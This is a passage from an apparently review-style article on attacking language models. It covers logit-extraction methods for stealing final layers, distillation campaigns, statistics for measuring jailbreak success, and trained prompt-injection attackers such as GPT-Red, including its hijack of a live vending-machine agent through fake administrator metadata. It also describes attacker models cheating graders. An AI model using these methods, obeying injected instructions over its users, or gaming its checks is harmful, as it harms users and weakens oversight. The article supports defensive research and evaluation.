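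Each column of **W** is a fixed list of scores, one per token, and the model's logits are always a weighted sum of these *h* lists. If *h* were 2, an attacker who had seen the logits for two different prompts could normally write those for any third prompt as a mixture of the first two. In general, the logits all lie in a space of *h* dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. The attacker can therefore find *h* by collecting logits for random prompts until new ones stop adding dimensions, then counting the dimensions.

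Carlini, Paleka and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The number of dimensions stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width. Rounding errors add faint extra dimensions, so in practice the attacker looks for a sharp drop in the strength of the dimensions. This method estimated the width to within two dimensions on five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

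The attacker can also recover **W** from the same logits, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. The logits can't be used to determine the mixing because a matching change in the rest of the model would leave them the same. In LLaMA 7B, **W** has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 2% of all the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers.

Commercial services did not return full sets of logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to chosen tokens. A large bias *B* would push any token *i* into the top five. If *y* stands for the reported log-probabilities and *R* is the token that was likeliest to begin with, the difference between the two original logits is

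*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*

Each query gave the attacker four such differences. To find the width *h*, the attacker needed logits for only slightly more than *h* tokens, not the whole vocabulary. For a width of 2,048, this takes about a million short queries.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues used this method to find the widths of five OpenAI models, which OpenAI confirmed were right. They also recovered the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and then deleted the data. They estimated that extracting the final layer of a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $2,000, but they did not do it.

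### How providers responded

After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack, the companies changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. One of the researchers' suggestions was to stop users from combining token biases with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. But as long as users can add biases, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, then estimate its logit from the amount needed. *Better Language Model Inversion* noted in 2025 that OpenAI's interface still offered biases and the log-probability of the most likely token.

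Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that an attacker can use biases to recover the actual values of logits as well as the differences between them. Computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, so adding a bias can round two slightly different logits to the same value. The attacker works out the logits by observing when this rounding changes the chosen token. Under certain assumptions about the arithmetic, recovering a pair of logits takes at most 52 queries. In a separate experiment, Chen and Gong recovered the final layer of a small model, up to the same kind of mixing, from its chosen tokens alone. They also describe a condition under which a service can prevent the rounding leak by subtracting the highest logit from all the others before adding the bias.

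Services that still return token probabilities usually limit how many. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 as the typical maximum. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) calculates how much such a limit hides. When a service returns accurate probabilities for the top tokens, an attacker's remaining uncertainty depends on the total probability of the rest. If the top 20 account for 99% of the probability, the attacker doesn't know how the other 1% is divided among the remaining tokens. But an attacker doesn't need exact probabilities to copy a model's skills.

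### Distillation

Distillation is the practical way to copy a large language model. A developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. If *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer to question *x*, and *q* is the probability the student gives each token, training minimises

−Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

This is ordinary fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers in place of human-written examples. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, and its weights will not resemble the teacher's. The attack needs only the teacher's text output, which a provider can't withhold without closing the service. Attackers can also use the student as a surrogate for developing attacks against the teacher.

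Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation. Its report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and could reuse them without paying for more queries to o1.

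Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for powerful chips. It works best for transferring particular skills to a model that is cheaper to run. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

### The dispute between the United States and China

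In February 2026, according to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been targets of distillation attacks. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so per-account limits might not have caught the activity. In April the White House made a similar accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House official Michael Kratsios warned that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

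In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also accuse Chinese companies of using proxy networks to get around regional restrictions and hide where requests came from. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its scale, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

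Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It alleges that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that August and September. DeepSeek could have used newer models to train later versions of its own, but not before those newer models were released. The advisory also alleges that Moonshot distilled GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and adapt. These problems are a reason to be cautious about the specific claims, though they don't show that the main accusation is false.

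China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). In July talks with the US Commerce Department, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

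Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models. But using a model that its developer released for others to build on is different from using false accounts to copy one whose terms forbid it. Both governments accept distillation as a technique, so calling it standard doesn't answer the allegations about how the companies got access. Because distillation is not itself illegal, those allegations concern terms of use more than any clear ban.

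People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of queries can't settle this because it doesn't show how good the student models would have been without the teacher models' answers.

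The US agencies recommend that companies watch for unusual patterns of use and share what they find, since a campaign spread across several providers may look ordinary to each of them. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. This could harm innocent customers. A wrongly suspected software company might receive slightly worse code without knowing why, whereas a customer with a suspended account would know to appeal.

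## How attack success is counted

An attack success rate is a fraction, and whoever reports it has to choose what counts as a success and what to divide by. Either choice can change the rate severalfold for the same target.

Dziemian and colleagues report a 3.2% success rate for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which is 8,648 successes divided by 271,588 attempts. Participants saw how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Dividing the successes by submissions gives 12.8%. The 3.2% better reflects how much work a success took, while the 12.8% depends heavily on how well participants could recognise a success before submitting it.

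*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a smaller example from Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. Four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, produced a response that counted as harmful. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report didn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, even though a user normally gets one response at a time.

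### Per attempt, per scenario and after k tries

Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena, measured by the success rate per attempt. It was less than three times as vulnerable by the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, which was 37 of 37 for Gemini and 13 of 37 for Claude. The rate per scenario is more useful to a developer who wants to know which of an agent's tasks can be attacked successfully, however long it takes.

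The attack success rate per scenario can only rise with more attempts, so it means little without the number of attempts, which was about 19,600 for Gemini and 12,000 for Opus. It also stops being informative at 100%, because a model that was successfully attacked once in every scenario gets the same score as one that failed on every attempt.

The success rate after *k* tries, used earlier for Best-of-N, fixes the number of tries in advance and suits an attacker who can retry easily. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 article from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the average success rate on five injection tasks rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If every attack had been equally likely to succeed on each try, the rate would have reached nearly 100%, so some of the attacks must almost never have worked.

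Success rates also depend on whether the attacker can learn between tries. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its attacks on customer-management agents. Its success rate rose from about 37% in the first round to over 85% within three rounds. Three independent tries with a 37% chance each would reach only about 75%, so the revisions must have helped.

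The setting can matter even more than the number of tries. The 78.6% success rate mentioned earlier was measured after 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 while it was operating a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that the rate after 200 attempts was zero in a constrained coding environment.

### Errors by the judge

Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attacks, of which 1% succeed. The judge catches 95% of the successes and wrongly flags 3% of the failures. It flags 95 of the 100 successes and 297 of the 9,900 failures, or 392 attacks in total. The reported success rate is 3.9%, and about three quarters of the reported successes are actually failures, even though the judge is right 97% of the time.

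If *a* is the true success rate, *s* the share of successes the judge catches and *f* the share of failures it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

*r* = *s* · *a* + *f* · (1 − *a*)

and solving for the true rate gives

*a* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0392 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03), or 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which statisticians published in 1978. They also point out that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The judge in the example makes the success rate look too high when the true rate is below 37.5% and too low when it is above.

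To estimate *s* and *f* for the correction, testers need people to label some of the responses. When few attacks succeed, a small error in *f* has a large effect. If *f* were 2.5% instead of 3%, a reported rate of 3.9% would mean a true rate of 1.5%. If *f* were 3.5%, the true rate would be 0.5%. Estimating *f* to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 human-labelled failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together, because it then divides by a number near zero.

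A judge can also miss most of what it should catch. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that checked agents handling transactions recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure. It reported no failures in one batch, but without human labels we can't infer the true rate from that result.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to test how well four judges classified responses to attacks on four open models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than guessing. They would do better in normal use, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. But a reported success rate counts flagged responses, so errors on them matter most. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost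 unanimous and wrong.

### Attacks that please the judge

An attacker who makes enough tries can succeed on the judge's errors alone. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of failures and its errors are independent, 100 failed tries will produce at least one reported success 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95% of the time. Best-of-N, with its thousands of tries per request, is especially prone to this. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested before correction for false positives and the lowest after it. (This affects the original Best-of-N results less, because people checked them.)

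Some attacks use the judge's score to guide their search, which can lead them to outputs that fool the judge. The evidence that this happened in the audit is indirect. Human raters did not find the outputs consistently more harmful as the searches went on, but the judges' scores did not consistently rise either.

A judge's mistakes can also make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe the extreme case, a defence that runs the evaluation's own judge on every answer and blocks whatever it flags. Its measured failure rate would be zero even if the judge missed successful attacks. Using one judge during the attack or defence and another for the final count reduces this problem, but only if the two make different mistakes. People should also check a sample of the answers, including some that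 the judge did not flag.

### What zero successes allow

As before, *n* independent attacks that each succeed with probability *p* have a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of all failing. The upper bound on *p* at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Kaur applies the bound to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If none of them succeeds, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. That is useful evidence about common failures but not about rare ones. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 independent prompts with no successes.

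Many test prompts are variations on a few templates, so they are not independent. A common correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 2%.

Counting an expert's messages as separate trials is a worse mistake. Kaur points out that someone who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. If five experts run separate campaigns and all fail, the upper bound on the chance that a sixth would succeed is 45%.

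A failed campaign is stronger evidence that a model is acceptable if the same methods usually succeed against unsafe models. Suppose a red team's campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure then multiplies the odds that the target is acceptable by nine. If the campaigns instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, one failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. These are Kaur's illustrative rates, and real ones are hard to measure. Testers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model they know to be unsafe, but few developers publish the result.

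The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past a model, and it works every time. A random sample of 3,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it, and the resulting bound of 0.1% would be correct for further random prompts. But an attacker can search for the prompt that works and then succeed on every try. In CAISI's tests on a 2024 Claude model, attacks designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

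### Whether the answer is any use

A model can comply with a harmful request but give a wrong answer. This is hard to check directly because few people can tell whether a weapon design would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, jailbreaking the models, and marking their answers. They also reworded maths problems to be about bombs, which triggered a model's real safety training. To make sure the rewording had not made a problem harder, they kept it only if the model could solve it with harmless things, such as unicorns, in place of the bombs.

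The jailbreak tax is (*B* − *J*) / *B*, where *B* is the share of questions the model answers correctly before it is trained or told to refuse, and *J* is the share of correct answers among jailbroken replies that aren't refusals. In maths, the tax was as high as 92% for some attacks, including PAIR, while many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy only slightly. An attack that always gets past the refusal but yields correct answers 10% of the time is less useful than one that gets past it 40% of the time and is then correct 90% of the time.

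Stronger models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 7.7%. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the attack on production classifiers described earlier, Opus lost 2%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making answers worse. That is sound advice, although the questions were multiple-choice and the loss may be greater on long practical tasks. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost an average of 40% under some of the jailbreaks.

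The measured success rate also depends on the threshold for success. Zhang and colleagues report that, in their tests of the SAGE defence, one attack succeeded on 67%, 22% and 15% of requests to three open models. When they counted only answers with operationally useful details, the rates fell to 24%, 8% and 1%.

An average can also hide which attacks do the most damage. CAISI's five tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to running a malicious program, and the 57% average weights them equally. A developer could lower that figure by fixing only the email task, which would barely reduce the danger.

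### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined fails the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for GCG on a Llama 2 model. GCG got one response per request, while the new method got 392 and needed only one to succeed. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The researchers liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

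They also sent 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers very random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best reached 88%. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the judges differed, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent strength may have come from retrying.

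Many of those 160 requests were also poor tests of safety. One asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests in the political category, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, answering seven arguably would, and answering two clearly would not.

Using the same judge for both models does not guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose half of all attacks truly succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model's answers, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes. On the second's, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%. The reported success rates are then 46% and 60%. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1, because two judges often misclassified its unusual way of responding safely as harmful.

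Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their models without announcing it, so two studies of the same product may have attacked different systems.

### What a report must state

Kaur reviewed nine public reports on leading models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. A reader who wants to interpret a success rate needs at least the following:

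- the number of successes and trials, and whether a trial is a message, a conversation, a scenario or a whole campaign;
- how many tries the attacker had for each goal, what feedback they got, and whether they designed the attack for this target;
- the target's version, settings and safeguards, and the date of the test;
- where the requests came from and how many share a template;
- what counted as success, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong in each direction for this target and attack;
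- separate results for tasks of different severity, with a check on whether the answers were correct and useful;
- a confidence interval, or an upper bound if nothing succeeded.

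## Attackers that are themselves trained models

Developers can also use attack success to train the attacker model. In PAIR and TAP, the attacker model's weights stay fixed, so information gathered about a target is lost when the search ends. Updating the weights after each batch of attacks can make the model better at attacking in general.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to test another. The first model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion weights answered them, and a classifier flagged tens of thousands of offensive replies. The researchers tried several ways of producing the questions, from simple prompting to reinforcement learning, which rewarded the question-writing model when a reply was offensive. They wanted attacks that succeeded often and differed from one another. Later attackers have had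 more trouble with variety, according to *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

### Why a trained attacker settles on one trick

In reinforcement learning, the attacker model writes an attack *a* for a situation *s*, such as a user's task and a harmful goal. Software runs the attack on the target and gives the attacker a reward *R*. A basic version of the update is

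φ ← φ + η (*R* − *b*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

where φ is the attacker's weights, η is the step size, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the attacker writes this attack, and *b* is the average reward of recent attacks. An attack that does better than average becomes more likely, and so do similar ones.

The simplest reward is 1 if the attack reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't. The drawback described in *Learning to Inject* (2026) is that nearly all of an untrained attacker's attempts fail. If every attack in a batch fails, *R* and *b* are both zero and the weights don't change. The developer could give partial credit for making the target more likely to comply, but an agent that starts to comply may still make the wrong tool call.

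This reward also pushes the attacker towards a single method, a problem researchers call mode collapse. Suppose one method works 60% of the time and another works 50% of the time. Using each half the time gives an average reward of 0.55, while using only the first gives 0.60. Training therefore pushes the second method's probability towards zero, although it works nearly as well. Methods the attacker has never tried earn no reward, so the first one that works can become dominant before the attacker tries better ones.

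*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared the range of techniques that trained and untrained attackers use. It sorted working prompt injections into 34 techniques, such as claiming authority or switching languages. One of the attackers tested was CtH, which its developers had trained with reinforcement learning. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated everyday tasks for agents, CtH succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios against an open Qwen model. Its successes covered 21 of the 34 techniques, and more than 99% of those successes included a claim of authority. The paper's own attacker, also called AutoPI, is untrained and works through the list of techniques one by one. With the same amount of computing, it succeeded in 42.9% of scenarios but covered 31 techniques. Damianakis and Psounis wrote both the list and the attacker, which favours AutoPI in this comparison.

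Variety matters because an attacker needs only one technique that works. If *r*(*c*) is the target's resistance to technique *c*, then

min over tested *c* of *r*(*c*) ≥ min over all *c* of *r*(*c*)

so a test that omits the weakest point makes the target look too robust. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but withstood it in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular kind of fake formatting. The general attacker could have used the same technique and evidently didn't make the most of it.

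### Paying for variety

According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, earlier automated attackers failed by either repeating known strategies or producing new ones that didn't work. To address the repetition, a developer can add a bonus for attacks that differ from earlier ones. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards* (2024), having the attacker write a series of attacks and rewarding it for making each one different. On prompt injections, the resulting attacks were nearly as varied as those produced by simply prompting a model.

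Zymet and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with a few thousand weights, to choose the attacker's instructions. Each instruction combines a harmful request with tactics that other researchers had collected from the internet, and with two tactics there are over 8 trillion combinations. For each of 500 random candidates, the model predicts how well it will work and how uncertain that prediction is. The system then draws a random score from each predicted range and uses the candidate with the highest score, so it sometimes picks one with an uncertain prediction over one that is predicted to work better. It never reuses a combination that has already succeeded.

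Over 10,000 tries against Llama-3-70B, random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time. The trained chooser succeeded 15.5% of the time when set to explore widely and 45.0% when set to favour what had worked.

### What GPT-Red can edit and see

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is an attacker model trained mainly on prompt injection. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much compute as it had for reinforcement learning on recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run.

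In each training task, GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few unimportant files. If the target is searching the web, GPT-Red might rewrite one search result. It can't change files that carry the user's authority, such as a coding agent's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the insertion point.

GPT-Red can also query the target through a tool. It writes an attack to a file and submits it. The tool inserts the attack, runs the target and returns what the target did, often with token probabilities and comments from judges. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write a program that tests many variants at once. This is black-box access, but with much more feedback than most real attackers get.

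OpenAI tested the tool separately with an attacker model whose weights stayed fixed. For the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded on more test cases when it revised one attack in response to feedback than when it sent independent attempts, and the gap widened with more queries.

### Seven steps of self-play

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which the attacker and its targets, called defenders, learn at the same time. Each round goes like this:

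1. The software picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender.
2. It picks an insertion point and a goal for the attacker, such as deleting files or sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender and submits a final one. The software discards the trial runs.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules. If it doesn't, GPT-Red gets a reward of 0.
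5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The software works out a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Let *V*, *A* and *T* be 1 if the attack is valid, if it reaches its goal and if the defender completes the user's task, and 0 otherwise. For an indirect injection, the rewards are then roughly

*R*(attacker) = *V* · *A* and *R*(defender) = (1 − *A*) · *T*

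A defender that abandons its task whenever it sees something odd will stop the attack but get no reward, because the reward also depends on completing the task. Without that condition, training could produce a useless model that resists every injection by abandoning its task.

The fourth step includes a check because an attacker can earn rewards by cheating. It might edit text that a real outsider couldn't reach, or exploit the grading program. In one task where the system prompt banned unusual symbols, an attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program would have counted the characters as a violation. In jailbreak tasks, OpenAI also rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. OpenAI judged these checks highly effective from its own inspection, but doesn't give an error rate.

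### Why it trains against many defenders

Attackers trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths rewards attackers for keeping a wider range. For example, if half the defenders always resist attack A and never resist attack B, and the other half do the reverse, an attacker that uses only one of the two succeeds half the time. An attacker that first queries the defender to find its weakness can succeed every time, but it needs both attacks to do so.

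OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring them to each defender.

Training against a defender that keeps learning also helps the attacker. In a smaller self-play experiment, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then rose when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly every version of the defender, old or new, so they hadn't just traded old skills for new ones. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker did well against the defender it had practised on but worse against others, and was more likely to collapse.

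The attacks also became more elaborate. Early ones told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later ones imitated the defender's own reasoning, so that it treated the attacker's plan as its own earlier decision. OpenAI says this technique was new when its attacker found it. But imitating models' reasoning was also the most successful strategy people used in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, so it isn't clear that training found something people had missed.

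### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI rebuilt the Arena's scenarios, which GPT-Red had not trained on, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-5.5 without the extra training roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack with no queries. It did much better with the query tool, but not as well as GPT-Red. Part of GPT-Red's advantage over people therefore comes from being able to test and revise its attacks, and part from training.

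The 13% human figure is probably an average over individual attacks rather than the share of scenarios that anyone broke, because participants in the original competition broke even Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 35% of scenarios. GPT-Red, by contrast, could revise each attack against the target before submitting it. OpenAI cautions that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

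Another test used a real system. Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise on, with three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the minimum allowed;
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50;
- cancel another customer's order.

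GPT-Red achieved all three on the live system, using fake metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a running product, though an outside attacker would first have to build an equally good simulation.

GPT-Red and the untrained GPT-5.5 each attempted ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones.

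### Using the attacks to train GPT-5.6

Adversarial training uses the same approach for language models as for image classifiers. OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6 and had used earlier versions of GPT-Red on previous models.

To test whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks it hadn't trained on, OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 withstood between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. That is a large improvement on earlier models, but the failure rate is still high.

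OpenAI then had GPT-Red attack each model since GPT-5.3 in the Arena scenarios. Its success rate per attempt fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. This isn't directly comparable to the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a rate per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 46% of the time. However, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that surround the model in a product.

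After a person corrected one grading mistake, the results showed that GPT-5.6 also withstood all the human-written Arena attacks that OpenAI reran. OpenAI reports that the model did not lose general ability or refuse more legitimate requests.

### When more attacks make a weaker defence

A study of a system called PIPETTE, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, suggests that a large collection of successful attacks can be poor training material. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers ran two existing attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. One was RL-Hammer. The other was PISmith, which Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, designed to train an attacker model through queries alone. The researchers retrained a copy of Qwen3-4B on each tool's successful attacks,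 then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen:

| Tool that supplied the attacks | Practice tasks broken | Working attacks found | Test tasks hijacked, worst of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to duplication. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it reuses the trick on task after task. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their attacker could satisfy this measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

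PIPETTE instead sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker a bonus for each success with a new technique. In the earlier example, suppose the bonus is 0.5. The trick that works 50% of the time earns an average of 0.75 while it is new, more than the familiar trick's 0.60. Rewriting the familiar trick in capitals earns no bonus. Once the second trick is familiar too, the attacker has to find a third to earn the bonus again.

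But the experiment is small. At worst, attacks hijacked 19 of 40 tasks on one copy and 11 on the other, and the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the original model. If the two copies were equally robust and their results independent, a gap of at least eight tasks would still occur about one time in ten. The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence in three of four setups, but if the odds were even in each setup, this would happen in at least three of them 31% of the time.

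The two tools also differ in more than variety, and by the researchers' own measure both soon produced little that was new. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that counting attacks is a bad way to judge training data than that duplication caused this particular gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) supports the point about counting. Damianakis and Psounis report that in its experiments, adding attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

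PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, standard injections worked less than 0.5% of the time on average on two small models. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. Since the training changed both the attacks and how the agent learned to respond to them, these results don't show how much the variety bonus contributed.

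### Searching over attack programs

An attacker can also improve without any change to its weights. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, had a coding agent, Claude Code, rewrite the program that produces jailbreaks. PAIR and TAP revise prompts within a procedure that people designed, while AutoRISE revises the procedure. (Claudini did something similar for gradient attacks.)

In each cycle, the agent studies the last results, forms a guess about why attacks worked or failed, and edits the program. The new version runs for five minutes, and the agent keeps it only if the score rises. The score is

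*S* = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + harm categories covered + targets covered)

where each term runs from 0 to 1. An attack counts as successful if at least two of three judges agree. Diversity and novelty depend on the similarity of the prompts' embeddings, so unlike PIPETTE's bonus they don't directly measure whether the technique is new.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether rewriting the program matters by running three versions of the agent for 30 cycles each against GPT-4.1. The first could change only numerical settings, such as how often to use each of nine starting techniques. The second could also add new prompt templates. The third could change anything in the program. In the later cycles, the three agents had average success rates of 46%, 64% and 79%, respectively. The unrestricted agent combined techniques in new ways and chose among them according to the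 type of harmful request, which neither of the others could do.

The researchers then used AutoRISE to produce two fixed sets of 200 prompts. On models the agent had not practised on, one set's average success rate was 17 points higher than that of the best existing set. Producing both sets cost $116 in total, far less than training a model like GPT-Red. However, the AutoRISE tasks were jailbreaks, so the two results don't show which method finds better attacks.

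### Robust to whom?

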